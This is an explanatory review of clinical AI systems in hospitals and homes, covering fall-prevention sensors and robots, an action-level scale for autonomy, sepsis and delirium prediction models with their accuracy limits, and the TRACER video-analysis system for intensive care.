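# Clinical AI agents in homes, intensive care units and operating rooms

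## What clinical AI agents are, and how far they have come

A clinical AI agent is a system that takes in information about a patient's situation and selects, prepares or carries out steps of care towards a goal, such as keeping blood sugar steady or getting a frail patient to the toilet without a fall. Agents build on predictive models, programs that estimate the chance of an outcome from data and leave the response to people.

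Most AI used in hospitals still only informs people. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) lists systems that flag patients at risk of deterioration, help radiologists read mammograms, draft clinicians' notes and route patients' messages. According to pharmaphorum's *2026*, a trade-press outlook, 71% of hospitals in 2024 had predictive AI in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's measurements, notes, orders and medicines. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts programs that work on static data, such as a finished scan, with systems that repeatedly perceive a scene, decide, act on it and perceive the result. A nurse can disregard a wrong estimate, but if a system that acts gives a wrong dose or makes a wrong movement, somebody has to notice and correct it in time.

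### One patient, four systems

Falls are a useful example because developers have tried so many kinds of system on them. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026), a review of remote patient observation, reports 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 patient-days in hospitals. A hypothetical patient, an 82-year-old woman on a general ward, takes a sleeping tablet, needs help getting out of bed, and wakes at five in the morning wanting the toilet.

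A risk score would have picked her out days earlier. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of In-Hospital Falls in Adult Inpatients* (Nishino, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from the records of 83,917 patients aged 65 or over at two Japanese hospitals, 2.6% of whom fell. It uses thirty facts from around the time of admission, including the use of sedatives, the ability to move from bed to chair, and the level of albumin, a blood protein that drops with poor nutrition. In the test data, the model that best identified fallers gave 259 patients a predicted risk of at least 10%, its top band. About 15% of them fell, but they made up only 40 of the 435 patients who fell. The score also can't show when a patient is about to fall. About half the falls in the hospitals' incident reports had to do with using the toilet, with a peak between 4 and 6 AM, and the score can't register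 that she has woken up because it uses only admission data.

A model with a better overall score can still miss more of the people who will fall. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, compared a model with the four-item check that nurses already used. The model had an AUC (the chance that a random faller scores above a random non-faller) of 0.79, against 0.65 for the nurses' check. But at the chosen cut-off, the model caught 46% of the fallers and the nurses' check caught 58%. The model's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms.

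A camera system can respond to what a patient is doing at that moment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, studied ceiling cameras in eight shared rooms of a South Korean cancer ward. Software represents each person as a moving skeleton. When somebody lies or sits on the floor, squats, or bends at the waist, it alerts the nurses' station and enlarges the room's video on the screen there. In a technical test, the system detected 99.7% of the falls shown to it. On the ward, there were 17 falls among 3,002 admissions with the cameras and 20 among 3,002 matched admissions from earlier years, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment for body mass and fall risk, the data were consistent with anything from a third fewer falls with the cameras to more than three times as many.

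One likely reason is that several of those postures mean the fall has already happened. Other sensors are designed to give warning shortly before a fall. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, a controlled trial, compared radar that warns when a patient is leaving the bed with an ordinary contact mat. Falls were three to four times as frequent with the mat, but there were only 27 bed-exit falls, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. With either device, a nurse still has to reach the patient in time to prevent the fall.

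Suppose instead that software reads the alert together with her record and drafts a response: a toilet visit at half past four each morning, a request that a doctor review the sleeping tablet, and a message to the nearest assistant. A nurse approves, edits or rejects the draft. A roughly similar research system exists for lung complications after abdominal surgery. In *A Holistic Nursing Surveillance Decision Support System for Postoperative Pulmonary Complications*, a small language model (a program that reads and writes text) receives facts such as age, sex and site of operation and returns a list of nursing interventions with reasons for each. This system does slightly less than the imagined one, which would also prepare the visit and the messages, because a nurse must still turn its list into work.

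Finally, a robot can respond itself. Hunt, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, put two low-resolution thermal cameras around a bed at the University of Nottingham. When the system predicts that the person is about to get up, a wheeled robot tells them to stay in bed, drives over and asks what they need. It then fetches the item from a table, where a robot arm loads it. Sixteen students with a mean age of 22 tried the system in a mock ward. The bed-exit predictions were right 79.65% of the time, and every error was a false alarm. The researchers also logged 66 operational errors, mostly cases where the robot steered around legs or an armchair and stopped too far away.

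Hunt and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when no nurse has to answer them. They do add less to the nurse's workload, but a false alarm can still send the robot to a patient at five in the morning because she turned over. The robot fetches water and fruit but cannot support her on the way to the toilet, so a patient who follows its instructions still needs a nurse.

### The five-part chain and two scales

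Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, break such systems into five parts. Sensing collects data on the state of the patient, the room or the robot. Inference turns the data into a finding, such as that the patient is sitting on the edge of the bed. Decision selects a response or sets priorities among several. Action, which they call actuation, carries out the response as an alert, a spoken prompt, a change in a device or a movement. Governance constrains the other four parts by establishing who oversees the system, who can override it, what it logs, which limits it must respect and who answers for the result. They did not count data protection alone as governance of decisions and actions. The Korean cameras blur their video and delete recordings after a day, which protects privacy but does not establish who must respond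 to an alert.

How far the machine goes along this chain without a person is its action level. The scale runs from A0 to A3.

| Level | What the system does | In the fall example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without decision support | A sensor records how often she gets up |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people keep authority over care | The camera alerts the nurses' station |
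| A2 | Proposes, prepares, coordinates or triggers an action that a person authorizes or supervises | Software drafts a toilet visit for a nurse to approve |
| A3 | Acts within set limits, without immediate confirmation | The robot drives to the bed and speaks |

The level depends on what happens to the output, not on how sophisticated the model is. A risk score is A0 while it sits in the record and A1 once it flags the patient to a nurse. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, the protocol for a Swedish ward study, describes a clear A1 case in which ceiling sensors classify movements and send alerts to an app, and staff decide whether, how and when to respond.

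Ragusa and colleagues rate maturity separately. M0 is a concept, M1 a laboratory prototype, M2 a pilot with real users or in a real care setting, and M3 sustained routine use. By these definitions the Nottingham robots are A3 and M1. The Korean cameras, in service from January 2022 until at least the end of 2024, are A1 and M3.

### The operating room, the intensive care unit and the home

The same action level carries different risks in different places. Staffing rules give a rough idea of who is present in each. The Government of British Columbia's *Ratio Definitions* (2024) sets one nurse per patient in intensive care, day and night, and one per four patients on a general ward. It sets 2.5 nurses per operating room, with at least two present in every procedure, in addition to the surgeon and anaesthetist.

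In the operating room, harm can develop in seconds, as when an instrument opens a blood vessel. The people able to step in are already at the table, so supervision depends on whether they can notice an error and take over in time. In intensive care there is usually more time, from minutes to hours, though very little if a breathing tube disconnects. A nurse is close by but busy, and each new alert competes with the nurse's other work. In *Smarter Hospitals* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Arnold Milstein, a professor of medicine at the university, cites a count of 600 bedside actions per patient per day in one neonatal unit.

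People who fall at home are often alone. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge for a year and recorded 265 falls, 82% of which happened when the person was alone. Even in care homes and other institutions, the figure was 80%. Of the 66 people who fell, 30% lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Many had call alarms but did not use them during most of these long waits. *Concept of the term long lie*, a review covering people over 65, reports a lower share, with almost half of falls happening when the person is alone.

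Harm at home can therefore develop quickly or slowly. A fall takes a second and the damage from lying on the floor builds over hours, while poor eating or slower walking may point to trouble weeks ahead. The person who can step in may be a relative across town, a call-centre worker or the patient. A system that acts alone therefore has the most to offer in the home, but its mistakes are also most likely to go uncorrected there.

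### From rooms that watch to systems that act

Much of this programme goes back to work at Stanford. Milstein, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the graduate student Albert Haque published a review in *Nature*, *Illuminating the dark spaces of healthcare with ambient intelligence* (2020). They defined ambient intelligence as physical spaces that are sensitive and responsive to the people in them, and used "dark spaces" to mean the parts of care that nobody observes or records. They proposed using ambient intelligence in intensive care, operating rooms and homes.

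The technical basis was ambient sensing, the continuous measurement of a room and the people in it. Depth sensors map shapes by timing the return of infrared light, and thermal sensors detect body heat. Stanford HAI describes a tablet by a hospital door that turns from green to red when somebody enters without cleaning their hands. The team chose a visual cue because clinicians said hospitals already had too many beeps. They also avoided high-definition video to protect privacy.

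*Ambient intelligence application in healthcare* quotes the review's comparison with driver-assistance systems in cars, which help while the driver keeps hold of the wheel. Nearly all the early examples fit this comparison, because a system detects something and a person responds by washing their hands or going to the bed. The review listed clinical validation, privacy and the transparency of models as obstacles to wider use. Stanford's recent work also focuses on detection. In November 2026 Stanford HAI's *Healthcare* page reported a video system that monitors intensive care patients for early signs of delirium.

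### How many systems act, and how many are in use

Ragusa and colleagues provide the most direct count of how far the field has moved. Their scoping review, released in November 2026 ahead of formal publication, maps the work on the topic without pooling results to estimate an effect. They searched three databases for English-language, peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to April 2026 on remote monitoring, assisted living and care robots. Two reviewers independently screened 448 records, and the final set included 93 papers describing systems and 20 background papers. They assigned each system the highest action level that its paper demonstrated.

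| Action level | All systems | With a robot | Without a robot | In sustained use (M3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A1 | 67 | 6 | 61 | 4 |
| A2 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| A3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 16 | 77 | 4 |

72% of the systems advise or alert and leave the rest to people. More than half (52) were laboratory prototypes, and 30 had reached a pilot. Only four were in sustained use, all at A1. Seven systems at A2 or A3 had reached a pilot, and none at those levels had gone further.

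Ragusa and colleagues suggest that advisory systems mature more easily because a person remains the last step before anything happens, whereas a system that acts needs rules for authorization, interruption and blame before a care provider can adopt it. This is plausible, but it rests on only four systems. Even if action level had no bearing on maturity, four systems drawn at random from the 93 would all be A1 about a quarter of the time. The review treats the pattern as descriptive. Its figures over time may be more informative. Systems at A2 or A3 made up 26% of those published in 2018–2020, 14% in 2021–2023 and 27% from 2024 on. Designers gave the systems hardly any more authority over those years, even though prediction methods improved.

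Nine of the 16 robotic systems reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 others, so the odds of a high action level were about six times as high for robots (odds ratio 6.33). Some of this difference comes from how robots are designed and how the review selected them. People generally build robots to do something, and the review included robots only when they belonged to a wider care system, which excluded many stand-alone machines. The figure is not evidence that adding a body makes software more capable of deciding. No robot in the set had reached sustained use.

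The papers on 24 of the 93 systems either showed no governance mechanism or gave too little information to tell whether there was one. This was most common among A1 systems, at 30%, perhaps because their designers assumed that a human reader was enough of a safeguard. It was also true of two of the eight A3 systems.

The review does not cover every kind of clinical machine that can act alone. It includes nothing like automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts doses by itself and which many people with diabetes use every day. Its search terms excluded surgical robots, and its focus on remote care leaves out most of intensive care and the operating room. Consumer products can also spread without passing through a clinical pathway. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that starts conversations and gives reminders, is on sale and in public programmes. Its makers do not offer it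 for diagnosis or treatment, and Ragusa and colleagues discuss it as a borderline case.

They also did not assess clinical effectiveness. An M3 rating means only that people kept a system running. The Korean hospital, for example, kept its cameras running, although Lee and colleagues could not establish what effect the cameras had on falls.

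## Predicting deterioration from patient records

An early-warning model recalculates a patient's risk during the hospital stay, so that staff can step in before the patient gets worse. The Japanese fall score used only admission data, whereas these models also use new measurements, orders and notes as they reach the EHR. Hospitals already use them on a large scale. One of them predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its supplier, Epic Systems, a US maker of EHR software, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were running the newer version (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

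### From the record to the bedside

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that is common in hospital patients and that staff often miss. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step a model for predicting the risk of delirium at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

The inputs are laboratory results, vital signs, heart tracings, admission details, and words from the notes that nurses and doctors wrote in the preceding 12 hours. The outcome label, which the developers trained the model to predict, came from the Confusion Assessment Method, a structured bedside examination by trained assessors. The developers paired each result with the patient's data from 24 hours earlier.

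Once a day the model gives each patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care a risk score between 0 and 1. The hospital set the threshold for high risk at 0.55. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. The alert is a colour in the patient list, peach for high risk and green for low, and staff can hover over it to see which facts drove the score. A delirium team examines the high-risk patients first and starts treatment if the examination is positive. This is an A1 system on the scale in the previous section because people make all the care decisions.

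### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a fairly accurate model raises mostly false alarms, because few patients are about to deteriorate. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on prevalence (the share of patients who deteriorate), sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of the other patients whom it does not flag).

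PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) deteriorate, a model with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 98 of the 980 who stay stable. Of its 114 alerts, 16 are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 14%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV only to 17%, while raising specificity to 95% instead would increase it to 25%. On a unit where 10% of patients deteriorate, the original model would have a PPV of 47%.

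The Mount Sinai model showed the same drop. In its training sample, where half the patients had delirium, 84% of its flags were correct. In test data with the natural mix of patients, only 14% were. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven percentage points, but most of the drop occurred because delirium was rarer in the test data. The AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common the outcome is.

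### When an accurate prediction does not help

A model may detect only what clinicians already suspect. If its inputs include antibiotic orders, as those of Epic's first model did, a high sepsis score can simply reflect a doctor's decision to treat sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested the second version for this problem by counting only warnings that came before the first order for an antibiotic, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of four health systems, so the model was not just reflecting those orders. The typical warning time could be much shorter when measured this way, though. At Oregon Health & Science University, it was 10.3 hours before sepsis but 3.4 hours before the first of those orders.

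The objection applies more strongly to the delirium model. Its strongest input is whether the patient is oriented, meaning that they know who they are, where they are and what day it is. Disorientation is already close to delirium, and it appears in the record only if someone has noticed it.

Another limit is that a high predicted risk does not show which treatment would help. A treatment's benefit is the difference between a patient's risk without it and with it. An early-warning model estimates only one risk, under whatever care the patients in its data received. Suppose one patient has a 40% chance of dying regardless of treatment, and another has a 20% chance that antibiotics would cut to 10%. A list sorted by risk ranks the first patient higher, even though only the second would benefit from a prompt visit.

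Changing an input to a predictive model does not necessarily change the patient's outcome. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports that a white blood cell count taken at two in the morning was a strong sign of deterioration. Nurses measure more when they are worried, so cancelling the test would not make anyone safer. Deciding how to treat a flagged patient requires evidence about treatments, ideally from randomized trials.

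Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents 30 of those deteriorations, the record shows only 20 deteriorations among 100 flags. An evaluator who takes the record at face value will calculate a PPV of 20%, even though 50 of the flags were right. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new model will underestimate the danger of the same warning signs and may stop flagging the kind of patients the old one helped to save.

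The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis label that Wong and colleagues used requires worsening organ function, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics can therefore help create the label by which the alert is judged correct. The researchers checked for this effect and found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the new model went live. They would have preferred to run both models silently, with the scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

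### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test of the model outside its developer's own studies. In several such validations, including this one, the model separated patients with and without sepsis poorly, and its scores matched the real risks badly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and finds an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs across sites ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

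The second version followed in 2022. It uses a different method, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, while the old one ran silently in the background. To compare the two fairly, they set thresholds at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better at every site. The old one had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14%.

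| New Epic model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely use another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

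The PPVs in the table count each encounter once, so they overstate how often the alerts a nurse sees are correct. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold came within 12 hours of sepsis. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts and the risk of alarm fatigue, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

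The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were included, the model would have given a usable warning for about 42% of cases there.

None of these figures establish whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and said that somebody should.

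### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) deliberately uses the effect described in the first objection, that a model may only detect what clinicians already suspect. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking more often, at odd hours, and by adding comments to the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the reasoning behind the system, points out that other staff rarely look at these comments. CONCERN turns the pattern of charting into an hourly green, yellow or red score that the whole care team can see, which may alert a doctor to a suspicion only the nurse had.

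The trial randomly assigned hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. It included 74 units and 60,893 hospital encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* reports that the units belonged to four hospitals in two health systems and that the trial ran for a year at each site. Randomizing whole units makes sense for a tool that works by changing how a team communicates, but it leaves only 74 units to compare, far fewer than the number of encounters.

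The instantaneous risk of death, meaning the rate at which patients still in hospital die at any given moment, was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. This is not the same as 35.6% fewer deaths. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, an announcement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which led the trial, also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and hospital stays more than half a day shorter.

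The first published figure for the reduction in length of stay was 11.2%. After a correction to the trial, the adjusted ratio is 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99), according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is a reduction of about 4%, or some five hours in a five-day stay.

Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. The published protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. Casey's article presents the rise as a sign of timely escalation. Although that interpretation came after the result, it is reasonable because deaths fell and patients who reach intensive care sooner may survive more often. Similarly, Yin and colleagues declined to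 rank systems by transfers because a change in either direction can be good or bad.

### What the other randomized trials add

CONCERN's effect on deaths differs from the rest of the evidence. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of patient surveillance outside intensive care, with a search that ran into July 2026. Their main analysis of deaths used six trials with 13,716 observations. The odds of death with predictive models were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the data were compatible with ratios from 0.61 to 2.31. The ratio was 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) for alerts based on fixed rules and 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) for continuous monitoring of vital signs.

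These ranges are too wide to show that any of the approaches is useless. The range for predictive models includes an effect about as large as CONCERN's, which this analysis excluded because the trial covered both ordinary wards and intensive care. The evidence on continuous monitoring is similarly inconclusive. The reviewers calculated that it would take 8,262 patients to establish whether monitoring cuts deaths by a fifth, and the comparable trials had 927.

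Some of the trials also had practical problems. In one test of CoMET, a predictive display, staff tended to move the patients who seemed sickest into the beds with the display switched on. This was reasonable, but it undid part of the randomization and could make the display look harmful.

### A delirium model at a second hospital

Only a minority of the 29 studies in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review, tested a delirium model on new patients as they came in or during routine ward care. Mount Sinai's delirium model has now run live at two hospitals.

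At the first hospital, the median monthly share of examinations that found delirium rose from 4.4% to 17.2%. This share would be expected to rise once assessors saw high-risk patients first, but the number of cases also grew, from 184 in one 13-month period to 519 in another about four years later. The later patients were sicker and stayed almost twice as long. More of them received benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium (45% against 21%), though at lower daily doses. Friedman and colleagues could not separate the model's effect on these results from that of the change in patients.

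The model's true sensitivity in live use is also probably lower than the reported 83%. That figure, along with a specificity of 90%, covers 19,615 admissions. With a PPV of 19%, these figures are consistent only if just under 3% of the patients had delirium. That is close to the 519 known cases divided by all 19,615 admissions, although assessors had examined patients in only 3,031. Unexamined patients were apparently counted as free of delirium. Since the team went to the flagged patients first, missed cases would mostly be among the unflagged.

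The second test used the model without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, a hospital in the same health system. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports an AUC of 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital. Over 9,020 admissions, the average monthly detection rate rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. The PPV was 25.9%, so about 74% of the flags were false alarms. This figure differs from the false-positive rate, the share of patients without delirium whom the model flags, which was 10% at the first hospital.

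Morningside's PPV was higher than the original hospital's 19.4% even though its AUC was lower, probably because delirium was more common at Morningside. Yesil warns that so many false alarms could wear out the staff. How much false alarms matter depends on what a flag triggers, which here is a bedside examination. When the team at the original hospital examined every eligible patient, fewer than one examination in twenty was positive. Examining flagged patients is a better use of the team's time, since one in four or five of those examinations is positive. The Morningside study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications, so it is still unclear whether patients benefit.

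### Which warnings changed outcomes

Accuracy does not explain the difference between CONCERN and the rest. Simple scores based on vital signs predict deaths with AUCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, but *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, finds at best small and inconsistent improvements in outcomes when hospitals build a response around the scores. Yin and colleagues suggest that a correct warning can fail because it arrives after clinicians have seen the problem, changes no decision, or reaches a ward where nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it. CONCERN gave warnings up to 42 hours earlier than usual methods and brought nurses' worries to people who could order treatment.

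A more direct remedy is an alert that automatically activates the rapid response team, the staff who come when a ward patient is deteriorating. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of such an alert by Nahass and colleagues. With the alert in place, the team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this is an association, and other changes in care could have contributed to it. The system is at A2 because the software triggers the visit and the team decides on the care.

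Both examples suggest that how a warning leads to a response matters more than a few points of AUC. Yin and colleagues are more cautious, since their review did not compare different ways of responding directly. Calling a team automatically also means that each false alarm takes up more staff time. In the worked example above, the team would go to 114 of every 1,000 patients, 98 of whom were not going to deteriorate.

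## Turning cameras and sensors into a description of the patient

The models in the previous section depend on what people enter in the record. Between entries, a patient may pull at a breathing tube, stop talking or lie awake all night without the record showing it. Delirium is easy to miss between entries because the usual test takes a nurse's time at the bedside. Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information*, note that intensive care nurses sometimes carry out the test for as few as 38% of admissions.

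Ambient sensing can fill such gaps because it runs all the time. But software has to turn the raw signal into a statement such as "the patient is sitting up", and the type of sensor limits which statements are possible.

### What each sensor captures and misses

| Sensor | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Posture, small movements, objects, skin colour, who is present | Anything under a blanket or behind a person or curtain; most things in the dark |
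| Depth camera or LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) | The shape and position of bodies and furniture, even in the dark | Colour, writing, what a small object is |
| Thermal sensor | Warm bodies, even in the dark | Fine detail, objects at room temperature |
| Radar | Motion, including breathing under bedding | What the person is doing, and often which of two people moved |
| Microphone | Speech, cries, alarms, loudness | Silent events; in a noisy room, where a sound came from |
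| Wearable | Pulse and movement of one known person | The surroundings, and everything once the patient takes it off |

Software can easily mistake a missing signal for a still patient. If a nurse stands between the camera and the bed, the video shows no patient movement, just as it would if the patient were asleep.

### From one minute of video to an answer about a whole stay

*TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions about an entire intensive care stay. The team is from Stanford and includes Milstein and Li, who co-wrote the 2020 review that set out the case for ambient intelligence. Between August 2021 and June 2025, wall cameras recorded eight rooms in two of Stanford Hospital's intensive care units, with two cameras in each room.

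The main technical problem is the length of the video. One hour from both cameras comes to about 2.4 million tokens, the units of a language model's input, and the Gemini models the team used accept at most a million at a time. A typical stay of 3.3 days comes to 188 million. TRACER therefore condenses the video as it arrives and goes back to the original only when a question requires it.

First, a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and outputs text, receives 60 stills from each one-minute clip. It labels each of 15 actions "yes", "no" or "unable to identify" and adds a short caption. Nurses, doctors and computer scientists together drew up the list of actions, which includes grabbing medical equipment, using an everyday object such as a cup or phone, gesturing, changing position, turning the head, and moving the legs to stand or walk. Four involve other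 people, such as a clinician touching the patient or handing something over. The software counts an action as present if the model detects it in either camera's view.

At the end of each hour, a language model combines the 60 minute-by-minute records with the medicines given in that hour. It writes a report with sections on the patient's movement, contact with clinicians, notable moments, medicines, and the timing of movement relative to medicines, followed by a summary.

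When a clinician asks a question, a third model acts as the agent and chooses which software tools to use. It can count the minutes in which an action occurred, read an hourly report, look up medicines and nursing measurements, or put a new question to the vision-language model about a particular minute. It can make up to 25 tool calls. To answer one test question, the agent has to find a ten-minute stretch in the evening when a patient was alone, using a smartphone in bed, and then identify which medicine the patient received within the next 45 minutes. This requires both the video records and the medicine record.

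The team used all three models as supplied, without training them on Stanford's patient data, so it could publish the software and prompts, though not the recordings.

### How often TRACER is right

To test the first step, people labelled 397 one-minute clips from 26 stays by hand. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of nine vision-language models, got 84.8% of the yes-or-no decisions right. Most actions are absent from most clips, so always giving the more common answer for each action would be right 77.7% of the time. When one of the researchers relabelled 20 of the clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets of labels agreed on 92.7% of decisions. The model's accuracy is only about halfway between the 77.7% baseline and the rate of human agreement.

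Precision, another name for positive predictive value, was 78.3%, and recall, another name for sensitivity, was 61.0%. Out of 100 real instances of an action, the model finds 61 and misses 39. Those 61 are 78.3% of everything it detects, so it makes 61 / 0.783 ≈ 78 detections, about 17 of them false. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives a score of 68.6 out of 100, compared with 45.2 for always giving the usual answer. Newer models raised the top score only slightly, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 68.1.

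In everyday use, a larger share of detections would be false, because the team chose the clips for variety and all the actions are rarer in the full recordings. The published figures imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 27% of the test questions, and that the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 6% of the rest. If the actions were half as common and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 60%. Most deterioration alerts are wrong for the same reason, since deterioration is also rare.

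The models also hardly ever answer "unable to identify". In a sample of 198,810 labels from the full recordings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never chose that answer, although staff must sometimes have blocked a camera's view. The software would have counted it as a "no", so a "no" in the record can mean that the patient kept still or was out of sight.

The hourly reports add new errors. Durante and colleagues checked 153 statements in ten reports against the minute-by-minute records and the medicine record, which supported 84% of them. Half of the errors were times that only partly matched. In three reports, the model wrote that the patient had received no medicine during an hour when the medicine record listed one, which could lead a doctor to give a second dose. The check treated the minute-by-minute records as correct, so it did not count errors carried over from the video step, and it could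 not detect what the reports left out.

To test the whole system, the team wrote 144 multiple-choice questions, nearly all with five options, about 264 hours of two patients' stays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The overall scores include eight questions that needed both video and the record, but the table has no separate column for them.

| Model and what it received | Record only | Events under 5 min | 5 to 30 min | Over 30 min | All questions |
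|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, no patient data | 26.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 40.2 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 475 stills and the record | 83.8 | 34.5 | 30.0 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| TRACER with gpt-oss-20b | 93.1 | 32.1 | 41.2 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| TRACER with Qwen3.5 9B | 95.4 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 63.3 | 57.9 |
| TRACER with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.2 | 36.4 | 52.5 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| TRACER with Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
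| TRACER with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.2 | 54.5 | 75.0 | 80.7 | 76.9 |

With the same model, TRACER scored 11.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 18.9) than the strongest alternative, which gave the model the record and a sample of stills all at once. Looking things up in the record is close to solved. Brief events are much harder, and they can be the important ones in intensive care, where a patient can pull out a tube in a second.

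Some questions are also easy to guess. Without any patient data, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 39.3% of all questions and 37.0% of those about brief events. The video and software raised its score on brief events by only about 18 points. Two patients are also too few to show how well the system would work for others. The best model answered 88.5% correctly for one patient and 68.9% for the other.

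### Looking for delirium in movement, light and sound

Durante and colleagues then ran the first step on all 280 patients in the study, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite because it costs less than a tenth as much as the best model. It is also less accurate, with a recall of 53.3%. Nurses had recorded at least one positive result on the CAM-ICU, the intensive care version of the Confusion Assessment Method, for 53 patients and none for the other 227.

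The patients with delirium acted purposefully less often. The researchers counted the minutes in which a patient used an everyday object, exchanged something with a clinician, gestured, or moved their legs to stand, sit or walk. The median patient with delirium did at least one of these things in 5.3% of minutes, compared with 14.6% for the median patient without it, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The largest gap was in everyday objects, which patients with delirium used 0.41 times as often as the others. Clinicians touched patients with delirium 1.20 times as often as those without it.

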